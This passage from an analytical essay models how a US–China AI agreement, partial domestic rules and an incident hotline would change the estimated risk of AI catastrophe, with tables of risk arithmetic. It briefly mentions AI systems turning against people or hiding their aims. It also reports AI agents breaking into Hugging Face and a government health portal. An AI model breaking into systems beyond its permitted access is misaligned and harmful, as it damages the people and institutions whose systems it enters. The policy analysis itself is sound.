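If Greenblatt's 7 per cent already includes the chance that an agreement breaks down, then an agreement that was sure to happen would leave a risk of 7 per cent, not 23.5 per cent. The overall risk would be 33.4 per cent if p is 20 per cent and 36.7 per cent if p is 10 per cent. The benefit of an agreement would be twice as large as in the first table.

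Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe given Plan A at 15 per cent, and there is a rough way to test whether that figure includes the chance that the deal breaks down. If it does, and that chance is 50 per cent, then the risk if the deal holds (H) and the risk if it breaks down (B) must average 15 per cent, so B can't be above 30 per cent even if H is zero. But Kokotajlo also thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us. Either he expects the world after a failed deal to be far safer than today's, perhaps because of what researchers learned while the deal lasted, or his 15 per cent describes a deal that largely holds. The same test limits B to 14 per cent for Greenblatt, which seems very low for a race that has started again.

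So the reading used in the first table is probably more accurate, but forecasters could settle this by giving separate estimates for an agreement that lasts and one that collapses.

### A poor forecast can still be a reason to act

Trying to bring about cooperation may be worthwhile even if, as a sceptic could fairly conclude from the first table, cooperation will probably not save us. The likelihood of an agreement matters for a forecast, but the value of working for one depends on how much that work changes the probability and how much an agreement would help.

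Each extra percentage point of p, whether from 5 to 6 per cent or from 50 to 51, lowers the overall risk by a hundredth of the difference between N and the risk once an agreement exists. In the main example this is (40 − 23.5) / 100, or 0.165 percentage points. That is more than Toby Ord's estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war this century, 0.1 per cent. A cut of 0.165 points in the risk of a catastrophe that killed most people would be worth about $1 trillion to the United States alone, by the method Shulman and Thornley use for American cost-benefit analysis.

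| Risk after a breakdown (B) | Change in overall risk for each extra point of p |
|---|---|
| 25% | −0.24 points |
| 40% | −0.165 points |
| 60% | −0.065 points |
| 80% | +0.035 points |

Someone who is more afraid of AI should usually value an agreement more. If H is 15 per cent and both B and N are 60 per cent, each extra percentage point of p lowers the overall risk by 0.225 points, although a 10 per cent chance of an agreement would still leave that risk at about 58 per cent. This forecast is much gloomier than the one in the main example, but it gives a stronger reason to seek an agreement.

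A low chance of agreement may still count against working on one, because the chance may be low for reasons that are hard to change. Suppose a campaign raises the odds of an agreement by half. A 50 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 60 per cent (3 to 2), and the overall risk falls by 1.65 points. A 10 per cent chance becomes about 14 per cent, and the risk falls by 0.7 points. A 1 per cent chance becomes about 1.5 per cent, and the risk falls by 0.08 points. The value of the campaign therefore depends heavily on whether the true chance is near the range in Plan A or far below it.

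The same effort might also do more good elsewhere. If p is 10 per cent and better safety work inside companies cut both B and N by one point, the overall risk would fall by 0.95 points. Achieving the same reduction by raising p would require an increase of nearly six percentage points. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's view that most effort should go into plans that need only a company's cooperation, or that of a small team inside one. However, a diplomat or an expert on inspecting data centres may be able to contribute much more to an agreement than to safety work inside a company.

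Making an agreement last reduces risk less when agreement is unlikely. When p is 10 per cent, lowering the chance of breakdown by one point reduces the overall risk by only 0.033 points, a fifth of the gain from one extra point of p. If B is 60 per cent, the two gains are much closer, at 0.053 and 0.065 points. In practice the two goals overlap, since governments are more likely to sign a deal they expect others to keep.

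### Partial cooperation

The formula has only two starting points, an agreement like Plan A or no agreement, but governments could do many things in between. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. One possible rule would let companies use no more than 20 per cent of their computing power for research and development, with the rest used to serve customers. Other rules would track chips and protect employees who report dangerous work.

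The Trump administration would probably object that America would lose its lead by slowing down. If Kokotajlo is right about China's dependence on American research, the lead would shrink less than the administration fears. If he is wrong, China could continue at full speed, and the next American government would have a stronger reason to abandon the rules.

Domestic rules would also make the planned incident channel more useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's report that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. This is now a practical concern because nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during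 a safety exercise in 2026. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

A warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The channel might therefore do more to prevent war than to prevent AI takeover. It would not limit what anyone builds, although a record of honest warnings might make later limits easier to negotiate. Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well each side protects the sensitive information it receives.

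The dialogue could move from incidents to common standards. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Since the countries already plan to compare testing methods, this would be a fairly small step. Neither would have to accept foreign inspectors, and each could keep competing. But tests before release would do nothing about a dangerous system that a company used only internally.

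Partial measures can matter more than a full deal because they are more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a full agreement, with the risks used above, and a 40 per cent chance of partial measures that lower the risk from 40 per cent to 34 per cent. That leaves a 50 per cent chance of neither.

| Outcome | Chance | Risk in that case | Contribution to lowering overall risk |
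|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 10% | 23.5% | 1.65 points |
| Partial measures | 40% | 34% | 2.4 points |
| Neither | 50% | 40% | 0 |

In this example the overall risk is about 36 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent if partial measures were impossible. Partial measures would be worthwhile even if they used up the political will for a full agreement, as some people worry, and removed all chance of one, because the overall risk would still be 37.6 per cent. But if they lowered the risk by only 2 points instead of 6, they would not be worth losing that chance. A hotline alone probably belongs with these weaker measures, while strict domestic limits on AI research might achieve more.

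### Can pessimism fulfil itself?

Expectations about cooperation can affect whether it happens. In the assurance game from Roussel and colleagues, each of two evenly matched states should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 31 per cent likely to do so. With the same technology and the same danger, both will race if they think the chance is 20 per cent, and both will pause if they think it is 40 per cent. In either case, both governments will appear to have been right.

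Pessimism can decide the outcome only when governments fear losing control enough to prefer a joint pause, but not enough to pause regardless of what they expect the other to do. The 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A also differs from the chance that a government would pause if its rival did. Both governments might be willing to pause and still not make a deal, because neither wanted to propose it first or because they couldn't agree on how to share the chips.

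Outside such a tipping point, pessimism may lower the chance of a deal, but not to the level pessimists expect. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance is 4 per cent plus six-tenths of whatever chance people expect. If they expect zero, the true chance is 4 per cent. If they expect 10 per cent, it is 10 per cent. If they expect 50 per cent, it is 34 per cent, so they were too hopeful. As they notice this and revise their expectations, the chance drifts back towards 10 per cent. Confident speeches would then raise the chance only temporarily. A lasting improvement would require raising the 4 per cent, for instance through better inspection equipment.

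Pessimism can also do harm by discouraging preparation. Even supporters of the equipment for auditing data centres estimate that it needs a year or two of work. If officials decide that no deal is possible and never pay for it, they will have no way to check a deal when a frightening accident makes both governments want one. What governments are willing to do can change quickly. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected democratic governments to order people to stay at home and pay out trillions of dollars in support within a few months.

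Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies and still distrusted each other, and Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project. Yet their officials were in constant contact about supplies and military plans. He thinks Plan A would look more like this, with hundreds of officials on each side talking all the time, than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. The alliance is an encouraging sign that rivals can start cooperating quickly, but these two had a common enemy whose armies were already attacking. An AI system that hid its aims would not be as obvious a threat. The alliance also ended soon after Germany's defeat, and Plan A would need to last much longer.

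Inflated forecasts of cooperation could still do harm. A government that wrongly trusts its rival may fall behind, and researchers who count on a treaty may neglect the safety work they would need without one. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races ends up 13 points worse off than if it had raced too, while a state that races when its rival would have paused loses 30 points. Too much suspicion is therefore worse for a state than too much trust in that case, although a government that expects to be cheated may disagree. Inspections would reduce the harm from misplaced trust, because a state that quickly caught its rival racing could resume its own work before it had fallen far behind.
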